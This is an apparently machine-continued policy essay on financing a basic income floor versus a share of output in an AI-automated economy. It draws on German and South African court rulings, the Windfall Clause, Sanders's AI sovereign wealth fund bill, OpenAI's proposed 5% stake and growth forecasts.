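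An AI company's pledge to fund a basic income would fail this test. A contract or statute could make the pledge binding, but the company might still go bankrupt or move its profits abroad. A dedicated fund has a similar weakness if its income varies while its promised payments are fixed, as they would have been in Paine's proposed fund. The state is the safer payer because it can tax whoever holds the wealth. It can collect from companies or draw on a fund, but if claimants can sue the treasury for the full amount, the treasury must cover any shortfall in a bad year for AI profits.

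The German state pays only people who cannot support themselves, and it attaches conditions. In the case that led to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 November 2019*, a job centre had cut a man's benefit by 30% after he declined a job, and then by 60% after he failed to take up a trial placement (ESCR-Net, 2020). The judges held that nobody loses human dignity through bad behaviour, but that the state may reserve help for those who cannot support themselves and require recipients to do what they can to end their own need. They accepted cuts of 30%, subject to strict tests of proportionality, and rejected the existing rules for larger ones. According to a Bundestag note on the ruling, the judges seriously doubted that withdrawing the whole benefit would keep people willing to cooperate.

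The result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a minimum. A 30% cut reduces €563 to €394, which is too little if €563 is the least a person needs for a dignified life. The court answered that recipients must be able to regain the full amount by doing something that can reasonably be expected of them. It even left room for withdrawing the benefit entirely from someone who refuses a real and suitable job that would support them.

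In July 2026 Germany tightened claimants' duties again, renamed the benefit, and abolished the initial period in which claimants could keep most of their savings (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *Wichtige Hinweise im Zusammenhang mit der Geltung des Merkblattes SGB II*, 2026). The court's main justification for sanctions is that they push people into jobs, so it would disappear in an economy with little paid work. A floor for such an economy should probably have no work conditions. If it has any, the statute should state the largest permitted cut as a percentage, so that claimants know how much of the payment is safe.

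### South Africa and the test of reasonableness

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, health care, food, water and social security. It requires the state to take reasonable measures, "within its available resources", to achieve these rights progressively.

Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people, more than half of them children, who had left a crowded and often flooded settlement near Cape Town and put up shacks on vacant land. The authorities evicted them and destroyed the shacks, and they ended up living under plastic sheeting on a sports field. In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), lawyers supporting them asked the Constitutional Court to define a minimum that the state owed to everyone. The judges declined, saying that they lacked the information and that needs varied too much, since some people need a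 house while others need only land or a loan. Instead, they considered whether the government's housing policy was reasonable, and found that it wasn't, because it did nothing for people in desperate need.

The state therefore lost, but the judgment gave no individual a right to a house or even a tent on demand. The court declared what a reasonable programme must include and left the government to write one. A national emergency housing programme followed in 2004, but Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

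The court took the same approach to water in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009). The city gave each household 6,000 litres free a month, and prepaid meters in the Soweto township of Phiri cut off the supply when that ran out, unless residents bought more. The allowance came to 50 litres per person a day in a household of four, 25 in a household of eight and 12.5 in a household of sixteen, and several poor families often shared one meter. The High Court ordered the city to provide 50 litres per person a day, and the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to 42. The Constitutional Court set no amount and upheld the city's policy as reasonable.

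The judges argued that elected governments are better placed than courts to investigate what people need and what the budget allows. The lower courts' rulings give this argument some support, since they reached different numbers from much the same evidence. The judges also thought that a fixed quantity would be too rigid for a right that should expand over time. The city had improved its allowance for poor households during the case, and the judges took this as a sign that litigation can make a government justify and revise its policy without a court-ordered quantity, although that was little help to a large household that had used up its water by the middle of the month.

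South African judges have been much bolder when someone else has already decided what people are owed. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), they again refused to define a minimum, but ordered the government to make available in public hospitals a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The government had approved the drug, and the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. In 2017 the company that delivered the country's social grants was about to stop because its contract was ending and the responsible agency had found no replacement. The court ordered the agency and the company to keep paying about 17 million grants. Legislation and regulations already set the amounts and conditions, so the judges did not have to decide how much a child needs.

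### The minimum core

The definition that the lawyers in *Grootboom* wanted came from the United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee monitors a 1966 treaty that, like South Africa's constitution, lets states achieve many rights gradually and within their means. But in General Comment 3 (1990), the committee said that every state has a "minimum core obligation" to provide at least the essential level of each right. A state where many people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education is presumed to be in breach. It can blame a lack of resources only if it shows that it has made every effort to use all the resources it has for these needs first.

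The doctrine's main advantage is that it reverses the burden of proof. The state has to show that it could not have done better, so a hungry claimant does not have to show that a national budget is unreasonable. The doctrine also puts the most urgent needs first. David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, defends the minimum core in *Poverty and Fundamental Rights* (2007). He argues that the test of reasonableness is empty without something like it, because nobody can say whether a water policy reasonably meets a need without first saying how much water people need.

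Critics reply that the committee has never said precisely what the core contains. Katharine Young called it "a concept in search of content" in a 2008 article. A single core for all countries would be trivial in Norway or unaffordable in Malawi, while a core that varied with national wealth would not be a universal minimum. Sandra Liebenberg, another South African scholar, worries that governments would treat the minimum as all they owed, and that people just above it would lose their claim to anything more. The South African judges said in 2002 that no state could immediately give everyone even a core service.

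Abundance would remove some of these objections. A state that shares in output of $300 trillion a year cannot easily plead a lack of resources. Drafters could therefore leave out "within its available resources", a phrase the German right never contained. But Liebenberg's worry would become more serious as the economy grew, and judges would still have no obvious way to choose a number.

### Giving the court a number

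German judges once set the minimum amount themselves. Germany had paid asylum seekers a separate, lower benefit, which parliament had left unchanged since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30%. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the amount was evidently insufficient and ordered higher payments until parliament acted. This raised a single adult's benefit from about €224 to about €336 a month. The judges could derive the new figure from the rates that parliament had recently calculated for everyone else.

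A statute can provide such a figure from the beginning. It should state the method for calculating the figure, who pays, and what happens if the government fails to apply the method. A cautious judge can then order an amount without having to decide what people need. A later legislature could still repeal the statute, so the right to a minimum is safer if the constitution contains it too. The constitution need not include the amount, which would soon be out of date.

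In the reference economy, the statute could require the treasury to pay every resident $15,000 a year and the statistics office to price a published list of necessities every five years. If a new calculation is late, or if the legislature sets a lower amount without giving reasons, the previous amount would rise each year with the cost of that list. If that cost rose by 3% in a year, the treasury would owe each resident $15,450, and anyone who received only $15,000 could sue for the missing $450.

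## Setting a share: of which total, at what rate

After a long boom, half of all income from AI software could be worth only a tenth as much to the public as a twentieth of national output, despite the higher rate. The base of a share can shrink until even the maximum rate of 100% would pay people very little. Anyone drafting a share must therefore first ask who will earn the money once machines do most of the work.

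### Hardware, software and the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues build their model from physical capital, human thinking and AI software. Physical capital (K) covers every machine that does something in the world, including computers and robots. Human thinking and software together form the cognitive input (C) that directs the machines. Output (Q) then follows a standard formula:

Q = (αK^θ + (1 − α)C^θ)^(1/θ)

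Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and θ is negative, which makes machines and thinking complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. Automated parcel sorting in a warehouse, for example, needs both a robot to lift the parcels and software to direct it.

Once AI can perform every essential task, software supplies nearly all of the cognitive input, and its share of total income is (1 − α)(C/Q)^θ. Because θ is negative, this share falls whenever software grows faster than output. Growiec and colleagues expect that to happen because a company can copy a program onto any suitable computer, but somebody has to build each computer and robot. Physical capital therefore becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income tends to one. The share of AI software tends to zero, because another copy of a program is worth very little without a machine to run it.

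Suppose θ is −1, α is one half, and a fully automated economy starts with nine units of software for each unit of hardware. Software earns 10% of output and hardware 90%. If software then grows a hundredfold and hardware about ninefold, output grows tenfold and software's share falls to 1%.

In the reference economy, software income would be $3 trillion both before this boom (10% of $30 trillion) and after it (1% of $300 trillion). A law that gave the public half of that income would pay each person about $4,400 a year in both cases. The table compares software income with two other bases, at rates that also pay $4,400 today.

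| Base | Rate | Payment today | Payment after output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-software income | 50% | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| Hardware income | 5.6% | $4,400 | $48,500 |
| Output | 5% | $4,400 | $44,100 |

Raising the rate on software wouldn't solve the problem. Even a rate of 100% would pay only $8,800 and leave nothing for the people who make the software.

The path to that limit may be misleading. Growiec and colleagues think the software share could rise sharply at first, before hardware starts to constrain output. How far it rises depends on how many existing machines AI could operate. If software briefly earned 30% of today's output, half of that would pay about $13,200 per person, and a public negotiating at that time might well accept that share instead of a $15,000 floor.

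The model describes where income ends up, but gives no dates or amounts. Its result also depends heavily on software outgrowing hardware. One of its baseline assumptions is that physical capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, and if the ratio between them stabilized, the formula would give software a constant share. Monopoly could also keep software expensive. The model leaves market power open and assumes only that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with the only AI model good enough for some task could charge far more. The case against software as a base is therefore that its income could easily collapse, and a drafter can act on that risk without being certain that it will.

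The result does count against relying on a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models like the one Irwin and colleagues want written into law early. Growiec and colleagues find that such a tax can reduce inequality in the short run but matters less as software's share of income falls. That share falls even if some essential tasks still need people, because scarce human work then becomes the bottleneck.

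Capital income is a better base if the worry is that wages will disappear. Suppose the public receives 25% of it and capital earns 40% of output. Each person gets about $8,800. If full automation then raised the capital share to 100% without changing output, the payment would rise to about $22,000, so people would receive more just when they had lost their wages. A payment set as a share of output would stay the same. But someone has to separate capital income from wages, which is hard when a founder takes her pay in stock.

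Even hardware may not remain the bottleneck. The model leaves out land and energy, and if sites or electricity ran short, their owners would collect income that robot owners had expected. A drafter who can't tell which input will be scarce in 2050 should prefer a broad base, such as all capital income or output, even if that means a lower rate.

### Selling permits to build robots and computers

Growiec and colleagues describe "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries agree to cap the production of robots and computing hardware. Companies bid for tradable permits to build them, and the state pays out the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

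Growiec and colleagues treat this as a tax on hardware combined with a basic income that follows capital income. It is harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because a company has to pay before it has the machine. But the link to capital income is looser than they suggest, because a company will bid no more for a permit than it expects the machine to earn above its costs. Suppose a robot earns $100,000 over its life and costs $60,000 to build and run, so a permit sells for $40,000. Ten million permits a year raise $400 billion, or about $1,200 for each person in the reference economy. If the government doubles the cap and competition cuts each robot's lifetime earnings to $70,000, a permit sells for $10,000 and twenty million of them raise $200 billion. Each year's robots then earn 40% more in total over their lives, but the dividend falls by half.

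Permit revenue therefore depends on scarcity, and falls to zero if the cap is high enough for everyone who wants a permit to have one. This gives a government that relies on the money a reason to keep machines scarce even after any safety case for doing so has gone. A permit that a company buys once also brings in nothing more during the robot's working life. Renting permits by the year would bring in continuing revenue, but that revenue would still depend on scarcity.

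### The Windfall Clause

A single company's profit is a narrower base. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract, before any of them is enormously profitable, to give away part of their profits if they become so. It defines a windfall as yearly pre-tax profit of at least about 1% of gross world product, the output of the whole world. Small payments start at 0.1%, so that a company gets used to paying and can't easily claim later that it never meant to be bound.

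The rates work like income-tax brackets, and each applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Company's profit as a part of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These rates are an illustration, not a firm proposal. In 2018, only the state oil company Saudi Aramco would have owed anything. Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output.

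O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. If a world population of ten billion shared the money equally, each person would receive about $49.

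If the same $5 trillion were split among ten companies, each would earn $500 billion, of which $232 billion would fall in the 1% bracket. Each would pay $2.32 billion, for a total of $23.2 billion, less than a twentieth of what the single company owed. With twenty companies, each would earn $250 billion, which is below the first threshold, so none would pay anything, even though the AI industry's total profit is the same in all three cases.

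This follows from the clause's purpose, which was to deal with one or a few companies capturing an unprecedented part of the world's income. But people who have lost their wages need the money just as much when twenty companies have replaced them as when one has. A law could apply the brackets to the industry's combined profit and divide the bill in proportion, so each of the twenty would owe $24.4 billion. A voluntary contract can't do this well, since the companies that signed would pay more because of profits earned by rivals that hadn't.

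Over time, the link to world output similarly stops ordinary growth from pushing companies into the higher brackets. But if world output doubled to $536 trillion while the company still earned $5 trillion, its profit would fall just below the 1% threshold, and its payment would drop from $488 billion to about $45 billion. The clause gives the public a share of profits that are unusually large relative to the world economy, so it could collect very little from a boom that raises profits across all businesses.

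An obvious objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) concedes that taxation might be better overall, but argues that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, whereas taxes mainly benefit people in the country that collects them. The second point is stronger, because a country with no AI companies can't tax their profits at home, and its people may still lose their jobs.

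The legal case for a pledge depends on signing early. Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a pledge satisfies this duty because a windfall is unlikely, which makes the pledge cheap when they sign it. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. As a windfall becomes more likely, the pledge's expected cost rises, and it becomes harder to defend to shareholders as a modest gift.

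The clause also leaves open who receives the money and whether individuals may sue for it. The proposal does sketch a version in which a company that passes the threshold issues new shares to a non-profit body, so that the public would also receive part of every later profit.

### Half the stock of the AI companies

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would collect stock from the start. Each company would hand over its 50% in new shares, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

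The tax applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. AI business includes data centres, the chips and computers in them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. If hardware becomes the bottleneck, the fund will own a good part of it, so this base is much safer than software alone. Companies that also do other business must split off the AI part, and the fund takes half of that part only.

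Congress may spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would begin with about $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000. That figure is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. To pay everyone a $15,000 floor at the same payout rate, the fund would need $102 trillion, almost fifteen times as much. If its value grew by 10% a year after payouts, it would reach that size in about 28 years.

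Half of an industry sounds like a very large share, but $350 billion is less than 1.2% of output in the reference economy. A simple formula shows why. Let h be the fraction of the stock that the fund holds, d the fraction of its value that it pays out each year, and m the companies' total value divided by yearly output. The public then receives

h × d × m

as a fraction of output. Here h is 50%, d is 5% and m is 14/30, since the companies are worth $14 trillion in all. The law fixes h and d, but investors set m. It depends on profits, interest rates and what investors expect of the future, so m can double or halve in a year when output barely moves.

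The bill doesn't give anyone a right to $1,030. It authorises Congress to spend the money on direct payments, as well as health care, education, housing and the environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". Congress could therefore spend all of it on hospitals, or spend none of it. The bill would fail the German judges' test of a specific claim against a specific institution. A drafter could fix this by adding one sentence requiring the treasury to pay every resident an equal part of the 5% by a fixed date.

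It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout may require the sale of the fund's shares, so the obvious source is dividends. Because dividends go to all shareholders, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Fast-growing companies usually prefer to reinvest their profits. If they paid dividends of only 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. The commission that runs the fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but that would leave the companies less to invest. It could also choose to sell shares, but that would lower h and give the public a smaller share of any later growth.

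The public would own half of every company and so bear half of every loss. If AI stocks fell by half, the payment would drop to about $515. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses and the government would not, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

### OpenAI's fund and the offer of 5%

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund could hold a range of long-term assets and distribute the returns. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. It did not specify a rate, the total that rate would apply to, a payer or a payout rule, so nobody can calculate what the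 fund would pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

In July, OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of its stock, under a plan in which other leading AI companies would do the same, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The plan was modeled on Alaska's fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. At the 5% payout rate in Sanders's bill, each American would receive a little over $6 a year. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion and pay each American about $103 a year.

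The deal would probably need an act of Congress, and nobody knew whether OpenAI's rivals would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children. That would considerably change who benefits, because adults who lost their jobs would have no account of their own. In August, Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) still treated the fund as an open question, and no agreement appears to have followed by early December.

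Sanders's bill has not become law either. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a fraction of stock stays a fraction of output

A fund with 5% of today's AI companies can end up with a much smaller part of what AI produces, even if it never sells a share. One reason is dilution: when a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. If OpenAI raised $213 billion by issuing 25% more shares at a fair price, the fund's stake would fall from 5% to 4%. The stake would still be worth $42.6 billion, because the company would also have the new $213 billion. But the fund would own a smaller fraction of everything the company built with that money. If a company grows mainly by selling shares, its total value can grow many times more than the value of its early owners' stakes.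 Neither NBC Palm Springs nor Axios mentions any protection against this.

Sanders's bill protects the fund from dilution. Whenever a company issues shares, even to pay its staff, it has to give the fund an equal number. If the fund holds 100 of 200 shares and the company sells 50 more, the fund receives another 50 and holds 150 of 300.

This protection is expensive for the other owners. Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to raise $10 billion from new investors. They will pay only if their shares are worth $10 billion after the fund takes its matching shares. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion although the fund put in nothing. The earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, the bill puts a 50% tax on the money a company raises by selling stock.

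Companies would respond by borrowing instead, because the tax falls on stock and partners' interests but not on loans. If a company builds its next data centre with borrowed money, the lenders receive interest before shareholders get anything, so the fund can own half of the stock and still receive much less than half of what the data centre earns. The fund could avoid both problems if it had the right to buy its part of each new issue at the market price. But it would need cash to do this, which would lower payments to the public in years when companies raised a lot of money.

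New companies are a bigger problem for the OpenAI plan than for Sanders's. A one-off gift of stock from today's leaders gives the public no share in a company founded in 2030. If newcomers earned half of all AI profits by 2040, a 5% stake in the old leaders would amount to 2.5% of the industry's profits. The Sanders bill taxes newcomers once they pass $200 million in AI sales, according to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The Windfall Clause handles newcomers worse than either plan, because it binds only companies that signed it, and successful newcomers reduce what the signatories owe.

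Even a fund that covered the whole AI industry would not cover everything that AI produces. A bank might replace most of its staff with rented AI, and if several suppliers compete for its business, the bank and its customers will keep most of the savings. The fund would own half of the suppliers but none of the bank. If output in the reference economy grew tenfold but competition held the value of the AI companies to three times its present level, the Sanders fund would pay about $3,100 per person, and its payments would fall from 1.2% to 0.35% of output. If the companies' value kept pace with output, the fund would pay about $10,300 per person, which is still less than the $15,000 floor.

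A stake in every large company, including banks and supermarkets, would follow output more closely, but it would still miss the income of landowners, lenders and private businesses. A share of output would include all of these. However, a fund can't own output, so a state would have to raise the money every year from reluctant taxpayers.

### The constitution and the critics

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) covers the Sanders bill and the industry's proposals. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026), the report warns that the bill could face constitutional challenges.

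Two grounds for a legal challenge seem likely. First, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Owners made to hand over half of their company could argue that it is at least as much their property as the raisins were the growers'. Second, the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the population would have to supply a tenth of the money wherever the shareholders lived, which would be unworkable for a tax on AI stock.

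The bill classifies the transfer as an excise, a tax on doing a certain kind of business. The Supreme Court upheld such a tax on corporations in 1911, and the government doesn't compensate people for taxes. But that tax took 1% of a company's income above a small exemption, in cash. Taking half of a company's ownership, including voting rights, looks much more like seizing an asset, and it would be unwise to rely on the word "excise" to avoid paying compensation.

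A drafter could avoid the problem by relying on a voluntary gift, like the one OpenAI has discussed, but it is likely to be as small as the giver wants. The government could also buy the stock, as it did when it paid $8.9 billion for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Buying $7 trillion of stock would cost almost a quarter of a year's national output, and if the government borrowed the money at 4%, interest would take $280 billion of the $350 billion payout. A yearly tax on company profits is on much firmer legal ground and could raise as much money, but it would give the public no shareholder votes. The statute could make such a tax the fallback if a court strikes down the stock transfer, so that claimants don't have to wait for a new law.

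Other critics object to the threshold. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that a $200 million test probably reaches well beyond the industry's leaders. Sanders could reply that this keeps new companies in the base. A stronger objection is that the amount owed jumps suddenly at the threshold. A company worth $4 billion with AI sales of $199 million owes nothing, but if it sells $2 million more, its owners lose shares worth $2 billion. Many companies would turn away customers to stay below the line. The bill counts companies under common control as one, which prevents owners from simply splitting a business in two, but it can't prevent a company from limiting its own sales. Brackets like those in the Windfall Clause would remove the jump. For example, the fund might take 1% of the stock at $200 million in sales and reach 50% only at $20 billion.

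Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. According to the sponsor's summary, a company that moves abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That should stop existing companies from avoiding the tax by changing their legal address. It would do little to stop a founder from starting the next company in Toronto, and an investor choosing between Canada and the United States would know that half of any successful American company would belong to the fund.

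Public ownership could also change how the government treats the companies. American Action Forum expects that putting officials in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, and Axios notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Zuckerman suggests that the companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that a bailout becomes more likely once the government is an owner. If so, the government's support could be worth more to the companies than the 5% of stock they give up.

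Sanders's bill addresses some of this. It bans the use of the fund's money to rescue failing companies, and it directs the fund's representatives on company boards to promote safety, workers' welfare and fair competition even when that costs shareholders money. It also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, which matters because an owner of half of every rival would profit if they all raised their prices. But Congress could still rescue companies with other money, and millions of people who lived on the payout would want it to. A commission that uses its board representatives to slow down a dangerous product may be doing what the public needs, but it will also lower the value of the stock from which the public is paid. Most people could accept that trade at $1,030 a year, but it would be much harder to accept if the payment were their whole income.

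## Testing both against mistaken forecasts

A law that has to support people for decades rests on forecasts, and some of them will be wrong. Its drafter can decide who bears the losses when that happens. The table lists six things that could turn out worse than the drafter expected, both under a floor that pays everyone and under a share of output.

| What goes wrong | Under a floor | Under a share |
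|---|---|---|
| Output is lower | The payer gives up a larger part of it | Claimants receive less |
| Necessities cost more | The payer's bill rises if the floor follows their price; otherwise claimants can buy less | Claimants can buy less |
| Employers need fewer workers | The payer collects less tax on wages | The payment stays the same, but claimants have lost their wages |
| A different factor earns the income | The payer's taxes may miss it | Nothing changes, unless the base is narrower than output |
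| There are more claimants | The payer's bill rises | Each claimant receives less |
| Growth comes later | The payer has to borrow or raise taxes in the meantime | Claimants wait for a payment they can live on |

If the reference economy has 10% more people than planned, the $15,000 floor costs $5.6 trillion instead of $5.1 trillion, while the 17% share pays each person about $13,600. A collapse in the demand for labour strains both arrangements because it removes tax revenue and wages together.

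Growth that arrives later than expected is easy to overlook because the forecast may still come true eventually. Suppose claimants accept a 10% share, which pays about $8,800 today, because they expect output to grow by 5% a year. At that rate, the share would catch up with a $15,000 floor in eleven years. If output grows by only 2% a year, the share will take 27 years to catch up, and claimants will receive less than the floor until then.

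### How far the forecasts differ

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public about the US economy up to 2050. The median economist expects output to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–49. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, that forecast rises to 3.5%, with a one-in-ten chance of less than 1% and a one-in-ten chance of more than 7%. The AI experts' median for the same case is 5.3%, with a range of 2.3% to 9.3%.

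In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) model growth only as far as 2030. Under three sets of assumptions about AI, their model gives growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year by then. They attach no probabilities to the three. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) treat 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely. They also collect predictions from AI insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15%, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more, and one Anthropic researcher expects the economy to double in some single years of the 2030s.

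The next table applies some of these rates to the reference economy for 25 years. Nobody quoted here predicts a constant rate for that long, so the table only gives a sense of scale.

| Growth a year | Whose figure | Output after 25 years | 17% share, per person | $15,000 floor, part of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Economists, low end with rapid AI progress | $38 trillion | $19,200 | 13.3% |
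| 2.5% | Economists, central forecast | $56 trillion | $27,800 | 9.2% |
| 4.5% | Moll and Imas, middle of baseline | $90 trillion | $45,100 | 5.7% |
| 9.3% | AI experts, high end with rapid AI progress | $277 trillion | $138,500 | 1.8% |
| 15% | Amodei, high end | $988 trillion | $493,800 | 0.5% |

Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their views of how capable AI will become explain surprisingly little of the disagreement. The economists in the survey, which closed in February 2026, gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. By September, Moll and Imas thought an explosion in capabilities was already happening, but they still expect single-digit growth. If the public waits to see how capable AI becomes before choosing between a floor and a share, the economic forecasts could therefore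 still be almost as far apart as before.

People who expect explosive growth argue that once machines can replace workers, the supply of workers no longer limits output, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise children. Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, but they doubt that the necessary conditions will hold. These include automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on the things AI makes cheap, and enough buyers to justify firms' investment. If people instead spend the money they save on care, in-person company or scarce land, those slower-growing sectors limit total growth.

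Small changes in the inputs also change the forecast a lot. Daron Acemoglu estimates, according to Karger and colleagues, that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over a decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and reached a very different conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with larger labour savings, taken from an experiment with office tasks, and estimated a 20% gain over a decade.

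Forecasts of employment differ as widely. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives their 80% range as 45.5% to 61%. With today's 270 million adults, the two ends of that range differ by about 42 million people. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling that far within 20 years. He also describes how AI systems competing for land could make food more expensive just as people lose their wages.

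These differences would greatly change the cost of a floor that pays only people without work. Unemployment in 2030 is 3.9% in the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues and 11.9% in the most extreme. If half the people in the reference economy are in the labour force, paying $15,000 to each unemployed person costs about $100 billion in the first case and $300 billion in the second.

Nobody knows how much of the new income workers will receive either. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.2% below what they would have been without AI if investors struggle to add capital, but 30.1% above if they can add as much as they like at today's rate of return. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes that owners of AI models earn a rent of about an eighth of output, and considers versions in which this rises to a quarter or almost half. In the reference economy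 an eighth is $3.75 trillion, so even a 100% tax on the rent could not pay for the $15,000 floor. If the rent were a quarter of output, a 68% tax would be enough. A country that imports its AI might collect hardly any of the rent, because it leaves the country as a licence fee, which ordinary corporate tax largely misses.

Prices can depart from a forecast within months. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its forecast of world inflation in 2026 by 0.3 percentage points between April and October, to 4.7%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). That average includes oil at about 41% above its 2025 price. The conflict that disrupted oil supplies also led the IMF to cut its forecast for Saudi Arabia's growth by five percentage points in three months, to a 3.3% contraction.

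Current data will not show when a large change might come. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effects on productivity and jobs are still small. Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects now are consistent with either modest change or the early stage of extreme change. Their scenarios differ little before 2028, so a legislature acting in 2027 would have almost no evidence about which one was unfolding.

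### Debt and equity

A floor works like a debt, which leaves the risk with the payer, and a share works like equity, which leaves it with the claimants. But a lender still loses money when the borrower can't pay. If k is the largest fraction of output that the payer can raise for the floor, each person really receives the smaller of

F and k × Y / N.

The reference floor costs $5.1 trillion, roughly what the US federal government now collects in taxes. If the payer could raise at most 20% of output for it, the payer could pay the floor in full unless output fell below $25.5 trillion. At $21 trillion, everyone would receive about $12,350, which is still more than the $10,500 from the share. At that level of output, the floor would pay more than the share as long as the payer could raise more than 17% of output.

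Borrowing can cover a short slump, but it can't make up for a permanent forecasting mistake. In simulations by Wossnig, a state that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue has to borrow at an interest rate above its growth rate, and its debt explodes. A payer that can still afford the floor may also stop paying, and a large rise in output could give it stronger reasons to stop.

When growth beats the forecast, the payer of a floor keeps the difference. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates the effects of AI adding half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in US business. After 30 years, output would be 16% higher and federal debt would be lower by 39% of output. Most of the improvement would come from spending growing more slowly than output, partly because Social Security raises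 existing retirees' pensions only in line with prices, so retirees would fall behind workers. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending lag in this way, because US spending on benefits outside Social Security and health care has kept pace with output over the past six decades. That is encouraging for holders of a floor, but it depends on voters who can press for increases.

### Fixed rent and sharecropping

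Economists analyzed much of this choice by studying farm tenancy. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps every extra bushel, so he has good reason to work hard, but a failed harvest can ruin him. A sharecropper gives the landlord part of the crop, often half. With a half share, the landlord bears half the loss from a bad harvest, but the sharecropper gets only half the benefit of his extra work.

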